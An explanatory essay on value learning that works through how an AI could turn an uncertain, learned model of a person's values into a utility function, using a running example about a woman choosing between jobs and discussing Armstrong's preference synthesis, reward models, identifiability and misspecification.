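# Uncertainty about a person's values when deriving a utility function for an AI

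## From a model of a person to a utility function

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which an AI system infers what people want from evidence about them, because its designers do not know how to write the goal down. The first step is to learn a model of a person's values and decision-making from their choices, statements or other evidence. The second step is to turn that model into a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The AI then picks actions that lead to outcomes with high numbers.

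Rohin Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most demanding form of the idea. An AI that imitates people can at best match them, but one that has learned what they care about could pursue it more capably than they do, provided the learning has separated their values from their mistakes. Shah treats this as a way to define the right goal, which he distinguishes from the practical problem of computing it. For the definition, he allows unlimited computing power and data, including the freedom to put a person in simulated worlds with false memories and watch what happens. Nobody has such resources, and a real learned model usually leaves several accounts of a person's values open, which the second step has to handle.

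### Utility, expected utility and candidates

Suppose an AI advises Ana, whose employer has offered her a promotion. She can take it, keep her present job or go part-time. A utility function for Ana assigns a number to each life that might follow. Since an action can lead to more than one outcome, the usual rule is to rank actions by expected utility, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the outcome's utility times its probability given the action.

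EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o

A job that turns out well (utility 8) with probability 0.75 and badly (utility 0) with probability 0.25 has an expected utility of 6.

The standard argument for this rule is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It starts from four conditions on a person's preferences. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity requires that if the person ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it. Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

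The theorem does not determine that function uniquely, because doubling every number, or adding 5 to every number, leaves all the choices unchanged. A 10 in one utility function therefore has no fixed relation to a 10 in another until somebody puts the two functions on a common scale, which is called normalisation.

So far the only uncertainty concerns what will happen. An AI could know exactly what each job would bring Ana and still not know which of those lives she would prefer. To represent this second kind of uncertainty, the AI keeps a set of candidate utility functions, each a scoring of outcomes that the evidence leaves open as her own, and gives each a probability. Bayes' rule says how evidence changes these probabilities:

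P(U | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | U) × P(U)

The last term is the probability of the candidate U before the evidence. The middle term is the probability that Ana would behave as she did if U were her utility function. No one can estimate it without assumptions about how she makes decisions, including how she errs, so the learned model has to cover her decision-making as well as her values. The resulting probabilities are the posterior, and the residual uncertainty is the uncertainty left in the posterior once the AI has used the available evidence.

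To choose actions, an AI needs a derived utility function that scores outcomes. The simplest way to get one is to take the most probable candidate and treat it as certain.

### Armstrong's synthesis

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published a research agenda in which he works through the second step piece by piece. Mindermann and Armstrong had shown in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone cannot settle the preferences of an agent whose rationality is unknown. Armstrong therefore looked for preferences in the small mental models people use to judge one situation better than another. He presents counting those judgements as the person's preferences as an assumption, which nothing in nature forces anyone to make.

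Armstrong's building block is the partial preference. His example in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) is someone going to the cinema who would rather bring a friend. The person's mental model contains the film, themselves and whether the friend is there. The rest of the universe could change without affecting the judgement. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives other examples, including disliking being punched and thinking one painting better than another.

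Armstrong proposes eliciting such judgements with one-step hypotheticals, brief descriptions of a situation that prompt a single comparison. Brevity matters because a question can create the preference it was meant to find, and a long conversation gives the questioner more opportunity to influence the answers. His earlier sketch, *a theory of human values*, discards judgements that people make in unreasonable situations, on the grounds that drugs or brain surgery could get a person to endorse almost anything.

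Each partial preference is weighted by how strongly the person feels. To make these preferences comparable and join them, the procedure first generalises, so that a wish to see this film with this friend merges with other judgements about films and about company. It then normalises the results. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had found no normalisation method with all the formal properties one would want, and that he was using mean-max normalisation, which sets the best possible outcome at 1 and the average outcome at 0.

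Suppose the promotion, Ana's present job and part-time work would pay her 90, 60 and 45 thousand a year and leave her 0, 4 and 5 free evenings a week. The average income is 65 and the highest is 90, so the income scores are 1, −0.2 and −0.8. By the same method, the scores for free evenings are −1.5, 0.5 and 1. If she feels twice as strongly about income as about free evenings, the promotion ranks first with a weighted sum of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for her present job and −0.6 for part-time work.

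Suppose Ana also wishes she cared less about money. This is a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences, and in Armstrong's scheme it raises or lowers the weights of the preferences it is about. If it cuts the weight on income from 2 to 1, the sums become −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and her present job ranks first. Her incomes, her evenings and her first-order feelings are unchanged, so the result depends on how much the procedure lets this meta-preference change the weights.

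Armstrong adds preferences together by default, but he thinks some are more fragile, namely preferences about what kind of person to be, such as wanting to believe only what is true. He combines these using a smoothed version of the minimum score, so that a large gain on one cannot easily make up for a severe loss on another. Meta-preferences can also change how preferences are combined, but only within limits, because the procedure must always produce an answer.

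Armstrong tried the whole sequence on an imaginary robot in *Full toy model for preference learning*. The robot sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The strength of its answer to a question varies with the phrasing, so each of its partial preferences has an average weight and a spread. The first synthesis rewards correct sorting. But the robot has no preference between a blue egg on the belt and a blue egg anywhere else, so the procedure sets the averages of those two groups equal, and some positions on the belt come out as good. A meta-preference that only the bins should matter then deletes the belt terms. This repair works because Armstrong gave the robot a meta-preference that happened to remove the fault. Another meta-preference, about the method, subtracts each preference's spread from its weight, so that unsteady preferences count for less.

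The procedure defines an ideal utility function, the one it would yield with a perfect model of the person's brain, full knowledge of the world and unlimited computing power. This function would draw on millions of hypothetical judgements that nobody ever elicits. A real machine could compute only an approximation. Armstrong expects the two functions to differ a good deal by most formal measures, but he argues that even a rough version would avoid terrible outcomes. The procedure constructs the ideal function, and Armstrong does not claim that it discovers a true one that the person already has. He aims for an adequate synthesis because he doubts that a best one exists.

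*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, by Charlie Steiner, criticizes the inputs to the method. Steiner suspects that much of the difficulty lies in eliciting partial preferences, a step that sounds simple, because the AI must recover the mental model behind each answer as well as the answer. He also distrusts meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine carried them out. Ana's example lends this worry some support, since a single meta-preference reversed the advice. Armstrong considers identifying people's mental models the more important half of the project, and he leaves most of that half to neuroscience and experiment.

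### Why want a utility function at all?

People do not have tidy utility functions, as Armstrong acknowledges, but he wants to construct one anyway, mainly for stability. Someone who would trade chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for the mousse can end up back where they started, and worse off if each trade carries a small loss. People notice and stop, but where they stop depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong expects such pressures to push any agent that can modify itself towards a utility function, and he would rather choose a good one at the start than leave the result to chance. He also values utility functions because they are easier to transfer from one agent or situation to another than other ways of specifying goals.

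Armstrong adds that utility functions are flexible enough to capture nearly anything. For instance, a function that gives 1 for obeying every rule and 0 for breaking any can represent a strict rule-follower. This is in tension with the first argument. If some utility function can represent any pattern of choice, including one that depends on the order of the offers, then having a utility function rules out very little, and the stability must come from which function the designers pick. It seems fairer to read Armstrong as recommending that designers fix the goal explicitly and early. That is a reasonable engineering preference, but it makes choosing the wrong goal more harmful.

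Other researchers reject the framework more broadly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) attributes four theses to what it calls the preferentist approach to alignment, including that human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences and that rational agency can be characterised as maximising expected utility. The paper argues that alignment has to go beyond approaches that treat preferences as basic. The objection matters here because using a set of candidate utility functions to represent uncertainty about a person's values still assumes that a utility function is the right way to represent them.

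### Reward models in current practice

Developers of language models do something that resembles value learning and skips most of it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or other AI systems compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that scores an AI's outputs, so that its scores predict the comparisons, and they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual formula dates from 1952 and bears the names of Bradley and Terry:

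P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the reward model's score. Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that it wins about 73 per cent of the time.

Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8* (2026), part of a course on training language models, notes that RLHF relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem while meeting essentially none of its conditions. Annotators' preferences drift, depend on framing and are sometimes circular. The reward model nevertheless combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste into one number, which also reflects the annotator's culture and the design of the interface. Lambert also finds it odd that RLHF practice makes so little use of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.

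This differs greatly from Armstrong's scheme. A reward model scores answers and usually pools the judgements of many annotators, whereas Armstrong's function scores states of the world and of the person, and represents one person's values. The formula allows for random error in the comparisons but not for a habit that the annotator would disown, and nothing in the standard recipe corresponds to a meta-preference. A single reward model is also, in effect, a best guess, because it returns one score per answer and does not record other accounts that would have fitted the comparisons about as well.

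### Ana's three candidates

Armstrong's weights and the probabilities over candidates are easy to confuse because both multiply utilities. A weight measures how strongly Ana feels about something she does care about, while a probability measures how likely it is that a whole account of her is correct. In the calculation with incomes and evenings, the AI knew how much Ana cared about each. Suppose instead that it has watched her work late for years, and that the record fits three accounts of her: she values income, she values free time but overworks out of habit, or she wants a balance between the two.

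In this example, each action has one known result, which keeps uncertainty about her values separate from uncertainty about the world. The three candidates share a scale from 0 to 10.

| Candidate | Probability | Promotion | Present job | Part-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Ana values income | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 2: Ana values free time but overworks from habit | 0.3 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 3: Ana values a balance | 0.2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

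Candidate 1 is the best guess, and an AI that treats it as certain recommends the promotion. But candidates 2 and 3 both rank the promotion last, and together they are as probable as candidate 1. The promotion is therefore as likely to be the worst of Ana's options as the best, and its probability-weighted score is lower than that of her present job.

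## Why uncertainty remains after learning

More evidence might show which of Ana's three candidate utility functions is right, or it might leave their probabilities unchanged however long the AI watches her, depending on why the AI is still uncertain. The AI may have seen too few of her choices. Her choices may fit several candidates equally well. The AI may hold a false assumption about how she makes mistakes. Or Ana may have no settled preference on the matter for more evidence to reveal. The posterior can be the same in all four cases, so the AI's designers have to find the cause some other way.

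### Too few choices

Suppose that Ana decides every working evening whether to do a paid hour of overtime or go home. The logistic choice model, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models, gives the probability that she stays:

P(overtime) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(U(overtime) − U(home)))

The number β measures how reliably she picks the option she values more. At β = 0 she picks each option half the time, and at very high values she almost never picks the worse one. From her choices we can learn only the product of β and the difference in utility, which is her scaled utility gap. If she stays on 73 per cent of evenings, the scaled gap is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.

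A record of 100 evenings gives only a rough estimate of this number. By the usual approximation for a proportion, the 95 per cent range for her underlying rate is about 64 to 82 per cent, which corresponds to a scaled gap between 0.59 and 1.50. With 10,000 evenings, the range for the gap narrows to 0.95–1.04. More data of the same kind removes this uncertainty, but a hundred times the data gives only about ten times the precision. At 250 working evenings a year, Ana would need 40 years to provide 10,000 evenings, and the AI would have to assume that her preferences stayed the same throughout.

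Some decisions are much more informative about a person's values than others. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider an observer who watches a doctor decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a patient who is not having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a patient who is. If the chance of a heart attack is q, treatment has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and no treatment has an expected loss of q(1 − c). A doctor who minimises expected loss therefore treats whenever q is at least c. If the doctor treats at a 20 per cent chance but not at 10 per cent, c is between 0.1 and 0.2, so the doctor regards a missed heart attack as four to nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

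An AI can't learn c from patients whose diagnosis is certain, because doctors treat them the same way whatever their value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that learning c to within ε takes a number of decisions proportional to 1/(p × ε), where p measures how common cases near the doctor's threshold are. Ten times the precision therefore takes ten times as many decisions, whereas the AI would need to observe a hundred times as many of Ana's evenings. This faster rate assumes that the doctor applies the threshold without random error, but Ana makes random errors. Even so, an AI would learn a good deal from watching her consider a job that pays more but might take her evenings, and nothing from watching her accept one that is better in every respect.

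### Choices that fit more than one account

Ana's 73 per cent fits a utility gap of 1 with β at 1 and a gap of 2 with β at 0.5 equally well. Observing more evenings cannot distinguish them, because the formula contains only the product of the gap and β. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about rewards learned from noisy comparisons, where scaling up every reward has the same effect as reducing the noise.

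This is often harmless, because both readings rank overtime above going home, and the size of the numbers matters only when the AI has to put several candidates on a common scale. It does harm when the noise varies between situations. Suppose that on Saturdays Ana picks a hike over overtime 88 per cent of the time, which is a scaled gap of 2. If her choices are as noisy on Saturdays as in the evenings, the hike beats overtime by twice as much as overtime beats an evening at home. If she is rested on Saturdays and her β is twice as high, the two gaps are equal. An AI that had to trade one of these things for another on her behalf would need to know which is true.

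The formula also fits a utility gap of −1 with β at −1. This would mean that Ana would rather go home but systematically picks the option she likes less. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that behaviour alone cannot rule out this odd interpretation.

Their argument divides a person into two parts. The reward function R, which does the job of a utility function in tasks with many steps, gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner p turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. The behaviour is then p(R). Mindermann and Armstrong suppose that the observer already knows this behaviour perfectly, in every situation, so that further watching cannot help. The observer still cannot work back to R, because many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. Applied to Ana's late evenings, they include these:

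- Ana values income and pursues it fairly sensibly. This is the pair (p, R).
- Ana hates income and reliably does what she hates. Her reward is −R, and her planner −p does with any reward what p would do with its opposite, so −p(−R) = p(R).
- Ana values nothing. Her planner makes her work late whatever her reward function is.
- Ana wants exactly what she does at every moment, slips included. Her reward is 1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other, and her planner takes whichever action pays most at once.

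An AI that believed she hated income would try to make her poor. Every possible reward function fits her behaviour when paired with some planner. Mindermann and Armstrong draw on an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to conclude that the AI cannot protect itself by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, its regret (the shortfall from the best available course of action) is at least half of the largest regret possible under some reward function.

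Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do, does not remove the uncertainty. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it down. Running the planner on the reward produces Ana's behaviour, so no pair that fits her behaviour can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The accounts on which she values nothing, or wants whatever she does, need only that description and a few extra lines, which makes them about as short as a pair can be. A sensible account is longer because it has to separate her mistakes from her wishes and specify how large each mistake is. For example, people will pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the silly accounts over the sensible one. It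 also does not distinguish the sensible account from its negative, which adds only two minus signs.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove the results about negation and about the shortness of the silly accounts, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the sensible account must be long, and support this with evidence that human judgements of rationality are intricate and variable. The results about negation hold even if the conjecture is false. Mindermann and Armstrong agree that nobody seriously believes Ana hates money and chases it by mistake, but they argue that people who dismiss the idea are relying on something other than her behaviour. People infer each other's wishes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions, and think that designers will have to build some in.

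The difficulty arises even between two of Ana's candidates that are not perverse. "Values income" and "values free time but overworks from habit" each pair a reward with a planner, and both can predict that she stays on 73 per cent of evenings. If they do, each new evening multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays where the AI's initial assumptions set it. The AI gave them 0.5 and 0.3. If a long record eventually rules out the candidate on which she values a balance, these probabilities rise to 0.625 and 0.375 and stay there, however many more evenings the AI observes. Asking Ana would distinguish the two only if the AI assumed that her answers report her values, because answering questions is also behaviour for a planner to explain.

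### What each kind of data can settle

Even if the AI knew how Ana makes decisions, some questions about her values would stay open, and which ones would depend on the kind of data it has. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what remains uncertain when the AI has unlimited data and a correct model of the person's decision-making. It groups together all the reward functions that would generate the same data. At best, the AI can learn which group contains the true reward function. That is enough for a given purpose if every function in the group would serve it equally well, but not if different functions would lead to different actions.

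One such ambiguity is potential shaping. If Ana gets 3 extra points whenever she arrives at the office and loses 3 whenever she leaves, the changes cancel out and her best behavior stays the same in every environment. (The amounts need a small correction if later rewards count for less than earlier ones.) An AI therefore doesn't need to know whether these points are there to choose her best course of action.

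Skalse and colleagues found a more troublesome ambiguity in rewards that depend on how an action turns out. Suppose that overtime earns Ana a bonus half of the time, and we infer from her choices that staying is worth 4 to her on average and going home is worth 3. The bonus could be worth 8 to her and missing it 0. Oddly, the bonus could also be worth 2 and missing it 6. Both pairs average 4, so she behaves the same way in either case. Now a new employer pays the bonus every time. Staying is worth 8 under the first pair of values, so she should stay, but only 2 under the second, so she should go home. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for a wide class of data, the learned reward can be essentially anything wherever the probabilities in the new environment differ from those in the old one. A designer can avoid this problem by assuming that rewards depend only on the situation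 and the action, but that is another assumption about Ana.

Comparisons have a different weakness, which Knox and colleagues illustrate with a small example. A safe action leads to an outcome worth 0. A risky action leads with equal probability to a win or to a loss worth −10. If the win is worth 11, the risky action has an expected value of 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5, so it is the better choice. If the win is worth 9, the expected value is −0.5, so the safe action is better. In both cases, a person who compares the outcomes in pairs and never errs will prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss. These comparisons reveal only the order of the three outcomes, however many times they are repeated, so they cannot show whether the risk is worth taking, which depends on how far apart their values are.

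A person who makes mistakes would reveal more than one who doesn't. Under the logistic model, people err more often when two options are close in value, so their error rate measures the distance between the options. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons of this kind narrow down the person's values further than unlimited perfect ones. They add that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. It also depends on having unlimited comparisons. In the example, with β at 1, the person would wrongly pick the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win were worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it were worth 9. No one will collect enough comparisons to detect that difference. A single reliable answer to the question "would you take the gamble?" would settle the choice, and answers about a range of gambles would determine the distances,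 as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

When a task can end early, a person's comparisons of behaviour may also not show whether an agent should finish quickly or keep going. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step it takes towards a goal, and the task ends when it gets there. It does best by reaching the goal quickly. If every step earns 2 more points, the agent gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. A person who compares equally long stretches of behaviour by their total reward gives the same answers in both cases, because the added points cancel. Knox and colleagues report that this ambiguity caused dramatic failures in their experiments.

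Knox and colleagues propose that people compare the quality of decisions rather than the rewards collected along the way. Someone who judges like this prefers the risky action if the win is worth 11, even when it ends in a loss, and the safe action if the win is worth 9. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind would identify the best actions. Their model also predicted how people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged routes in a delivery game better than the usual model did. This is encouraging for the delivery game, but it does not show that people judge jobs or medical treatments in the same way. An AI that guessed wrong about this would have a false model of the person.

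More of the same data cannot resolve any of these ambiguities, but different data can resolve some. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity than either alone, provided each resolves something the other does not. However, they found that most sources leave similar ambiguities when the environment stays the same. Observations from several environments look more promising. Watching Ana under both employers would show what the bonus is worth to her, but not whether she overworks from habit, because she could carry the habit to the new job.

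### Wrong assumptions about mistakes

Limited or ambiguous data leave an AI unsure, but a false assumption about Ana's mistakes can make it confident in a wrong answer. Suppose she would rather go home, with a utility gap of −1, but habit adds 2 to the pull of overtime. With β at 1, she stays on 73 per cent of evenings, as before. An AI whose model allows for random noise but not for habit infers a gap of +1. As the record grows from 100 evenings to 10,000, its range for the gap narrows from 0.59–1.50 to 0.95–1.04, although the true gap is −1. The AI still predicts her evenings very well, so testing its predictions on new evenings would not expose the error.

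Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which false assumptions of this kind are harmless. Let g(R) be how a person with reward R behaves, and f(R) how the AI assumes such a person behaves. Given unlimited data from a person whose true reward is R*, the AI infers a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). The mistake is harmless if the same behaviour is best under both R′ and R*. A stricter standard requires R′ and R* to rank all possible behaviours in the same order. Skalse and Abate consider only cases in which the AI's model can reproduce what the person does. These include cases, like Ana's habit, in which the AI's predictions are correct despite the error.

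Researchers often assume Boltzmann rationality, which extends the logistic choice model to many actions and many steps. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out exactly which errors this assumption tolerates. An AI that makes it will still find the best behaviour if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often. To rank all behaviours correctly, the AI can be wrong only about the noise level β. Skalse and Abate found that an AI that assumes the person always acts optimally has no margin for error. Ana's habit fails even the condition for finding the best behaviour, because she most often takes the action she likes less. This is what people usually mean by a bad habit, so the condition excludes the cases where a model of human error is most needed.

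Classifying a wrong model as harmless or not doesn't show how wrong the inferred values are. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the size of the error and concluded that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful view, although they begin with a result of the same gloomy kind. For any set of observations in a task with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, and whose reward the AI nevertheless gets badly wrong. The construction works by distorting the person's behaviour at precisely the actions that the AI happened to observe. Hong and colleagues consider such a person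 unlikely to exist. They then assume that behaviour responds smoothly to values, so that, for example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate becomes more valuable to them. Under a formal version of this condition they prove a bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / k) × average divergence between the model and the person

The positive constant k measures how sharply behaviour responds to values. The divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged here over the situations in which the person acts. As the model of the person improves, the guaranteed limit on the error falls in proportion.

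Their experiments agree with the bound. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person had to reach a goal of unknown value while avoiding lava and a nearer resting place worth 1. The person either underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or cared too little about later rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, the AI had to infer the position of a landing pad from the flights of simulated pilots, some of whom misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly. Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position fell as the researchers changed the AI's model of how people fly from near-perfect piloting towards the way these players flew.

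How reassuring this is depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a habit of strength h adds to the pull of overtime. Ana's behaviour then meets the smoothness condition, provided her possible utility gaps are bounded, and the inferred gap is off by exactly h. If the true gap is −1, the AI still gives the right advice when h is 0.2, because it infers −0.8, but when h is 2 it infers 1 and gives the wrong advice. The bound holds even then, because it doesn't guarantee that a bad model will work. The experiments also favoured the method. The AI had one number to infer in each task, Hong and colleagues assumed that unlimited data would identify it, and with the human players they improved the model by mixing in the players' actual behaviour. Someone modelling Ana has no copy of her behaviour with the mistakes labelled, and could correct one bias while missing another. This suggests that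 small, ordinary errors in the model often do little harm, but that nobody can tell from the fit to the data whether the errors are small.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the correct model of a simulated person's bias with inference that always assumes Boltzmann rationality. In random environments and in a driving task, using the wrong model harmed inference far more than differences between biases did. In one case, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward because a bigger one is further away than that. An AI that assumes the person looks further ahead concludes that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the big one. With the correct model, some irrationalities made inference easier, because a known bias can reveal things about a person's values that fully rational behaviour would hide.

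People also change how they choose while the AI is watching. Most methods treat the person as fixed and roughly competent, which is a poor assumption about someone still finding out what they enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from a person who is learning. If the observer assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can keep up by predicting that the person's latest choice is the best one. But it cannot recover how much better that choice is than the rest, because once the person settles on the best option, their choices no longer show how the others compare. If the person instead keeps choosing with logistic noise, and their own estimates of the rewards converge on the truth, the observer can recover the rewards from how often they choose each option, once it has fixed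 the overall level. So whether the AI can learn how much Ana prefers one job to another, or only which job she prefers, depends on what it can assume about how she learns.

Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have a model of human behaviour with no misspecification, except perhaps in narrow domains, so research will probably not remove this source of uncertainty. Designers can reduce the risk by keeping several models of human error in the posterior, such as one with habits and one without. The AI then remains uncertain whether Ana overworks from habit, instead of being confidently wrong about it. This helps only if at least one of the models is close to the truth.

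### When there may be no answer to find

Ana may not have a true utility function, at least not one detailed enough to choose a job, although the discussion so far has assumed that she has one and the AI does not know it. Her preferences may conflict, so that she wants the promotion when she thinks of her mother's pride and dreads it when she thinks of missing her son's bedtime. They may also depend on context. Or she may have no preference about part-time work because she has never tried it, and would come to like whichever life she got.

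Mindermann and Armstrong collected evidence that such dependence is common. In one survey experiment they cite, the order of the questions changed how people judged their own values. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some reversed their judgement after hearing an argument. Ana might choose the promotion if the interviewer asks about money first, and her present job if the interviewer asks about evenings first. A perfect model of her brain would predict both answers, but it would not determine which one is the real one.

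Armstrong calls what is left in such a case fuzziness, meaning a blurred boundary in a concept that would remain even for someone who knew everything about the universe, logic and human brains. He compares it to an image classifier, which learns from examples to separate cats from dogs and draws a boundary that no human had specified. He thinks an AI that learns from human examples which worlds are acceptable would also be constructing a boundary, and that probabilities describe this poorly. Fuzziness and uncertainty can also occur together. A measure of someone's preferences might be only slightly fuzzy, while the people using it were very uncertain about what it was.

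This affects what the numbers in Ana's table mean. If no fact makes "Ana values income" correct or incorrect, its 0.5 can only be a weight, a decision about how much that side of her should count. The arithmetic may be the same as for an estimate, but evidence cannot correct the weight, so someone has to defend it as fair rather than accurate.

Many people who work on value learning believe instead that there is a true answer and the AI's job is to find it. The mathematics of inverse reinforcement learning starts from a true reward function, and assigning probabilities to utility functions in the ordinary way presupposes that one of them is correct. Supporters of this view can also explain unstable answers. They can say that a person swayed by the order of the questions is making a mistake, like a person swayed by an irrelevant number when buying chocolate, and that someone with no opinion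 about part-time work may not have discovered it yet. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a film viewer who tries several genres before realising that they like thrillers most. On this view, Ana's true values are those she would hold if she knew the facts, had tried each kind of life and had thought it over without pressure.

This reply has force, because people do look back on some of their earlier choices as errors and continue to think so. Whether it works for all of a person's values depends partly on what would happen if, for example, Ana could reflect on the three jobs many times, with the same information but in different orders and with different people to talk to. If she always reached the same ranking, it would be natural to say that the ranking had been hers all along. If her ranking varied with how she reflected, no single ranking would have that status, unless someone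 could say why one way of reflecting was the right one. Philosophers have proposed procedures for such reflection, including John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Mindermann and Armstrong regard all such proposals so far as underdefined and disputed. Most likely some of Ana's preferences would stay the same however she reflected and others would not, so that neither view is right about all of her values.

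Both mistakes do harm. If an AI treats an open matter as a hidden fact, it will keep asking Ana questions she can answer only by making something up, and those questions may shape her preferences. An AI that treats a hidden fact as fuzziness will stop looking too soon and forever spend effort on values she does not have. Critics have raised this second problem against Armstrong, arguing that the waste could be enormous on a large enough scale. He replies that a known loss can be worth accepting to avoid the worse failure of pursuing a wrong candidate utility function as hard as possible, particularly if people's values bring diminishing benefits as resources grow.

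### Telling the sources apart

The table gives designers a starting point, but the sources can occur together, and some of their signs are unreliable. Ana's answers may vary because she is tired or because she has no settled view, and asking more questions would average out only the variation caused by fatigue. A false model may give no sign at all.

| Source of uncertainty | Sign | Does more of the same data remove it? | Remedy |
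|---|---|---|---|
| Limited, noisy data | The range keeps narrowing as choices accumulate | Yes, but slowly | More choices, especially close calls on which the candidates disagree |
| Non-identifiability | Different candidates predict the data equally well, and the ratio of their probabilities stops moving | No | Choices between gambles or in new circumstances; where the planner is unknown, an explicit assumption about what counts as a mistake |
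| Misspecification | Choices, statements and later regrets support confident but incompatible conclusions; sometimes no sign | No, and false confidence grows | A better model of error, several rival models kept in the posterior, and evidence from outside the original data |
| Indeterminacy | Answers still depend on order or setting after the person has had information and time to reflect | No | An open decision about how much weight each side should have, or a range of acceptable answers in place of one |

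## Combining the candidates into one utility function

Ana's AI has three candidate utility functions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and it needs one derived utility function to act on. The most direct way to carry the uncertainty into that function is to average the candidates, weighting each by its probability:

U(o) = Σ P(Uᵢ) × Uᵢ(o), summed over the candidates Uᵢ

For the promotion this gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.8. Her present job scores 6.2 and part-time work 4.0, so the advice changes from the promotion to the present job. The present job is her best option only under candidate 3, the least probable of the three, but it has the highest average because it scores fairly well under all of them. Averaging does not always favour the compromise. If the present job scored 5 instead of 6 under candidates 1 and 2, its average would be 5.4, below the promotion's 5.8.

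Another advantage of the average over the best guess is that it does not depend on how finely the AI divides the candidates. Suppose the AI splits candidate 1 into "values income for security" and "values income for status", each with probability 0.25 and the same scores as before. Candidate 2 is now the most probable, so an AI that follows its best guess switches from recommending the promotion to recommending part-time work, although it has learned nothing about Ana. The averages stay at 5.8, 6.2 and 4.0. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes the same objection to following one's favourite moral theory. Under that rule, someone who is 90 per cent confident in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions of it, and 10 per cent confident in egoism would have to act as an egoist.

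### What is left of the uncertainty

The average is a single, fixed utility function. An AI that maximises it and cannot learn more about Ana behaves exactly like one whose programmers entered 5.8, 6.2 and 4.0 with no uncertainty.

In *Moral uncertainty*, Yudkowsky uses two examples to show when uncertainty about the utility function affects what an agent does. Suppose that eating cake is worth 8 to an agent if Lee Harvey Oswald shot Kennedy and 10 if he did not. This agent has a reason to study history, even though it will never be sure. Suppose instead that the right utility function depends on a coin that someone flipped inside a sealed box and then destroyed. If the agent can never find out how the coin landed, it acts as if it had one constant utility function, the average of the two. Averaging therefore changes which function the AI maximises, but not how hard it maximises it. Any caution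 has to come from the numbers in the average or from the prospect of learning more, and that prospect also affects when the AI should ask.

Averaging can even leave the original function unchanged. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong writes the true utility function as U = V + W, where V is a proxy and W is the unknown error. If every possible error W is as probable as its opposite −W, the errors cancel in the average and the AI maximises V as though the proxy were perfect. In Ana's case, suppose the proxy is candidate 1, with scores of 10, 6 and 0, and the truth is equally likely to be candidate 2 (0, 6, 10) or its mirror image around the proxy (20, 6, −10). The average of those two is 10, 6, 0, so the AI still recommends the promotion even though it is certain that the proxy is wrong.

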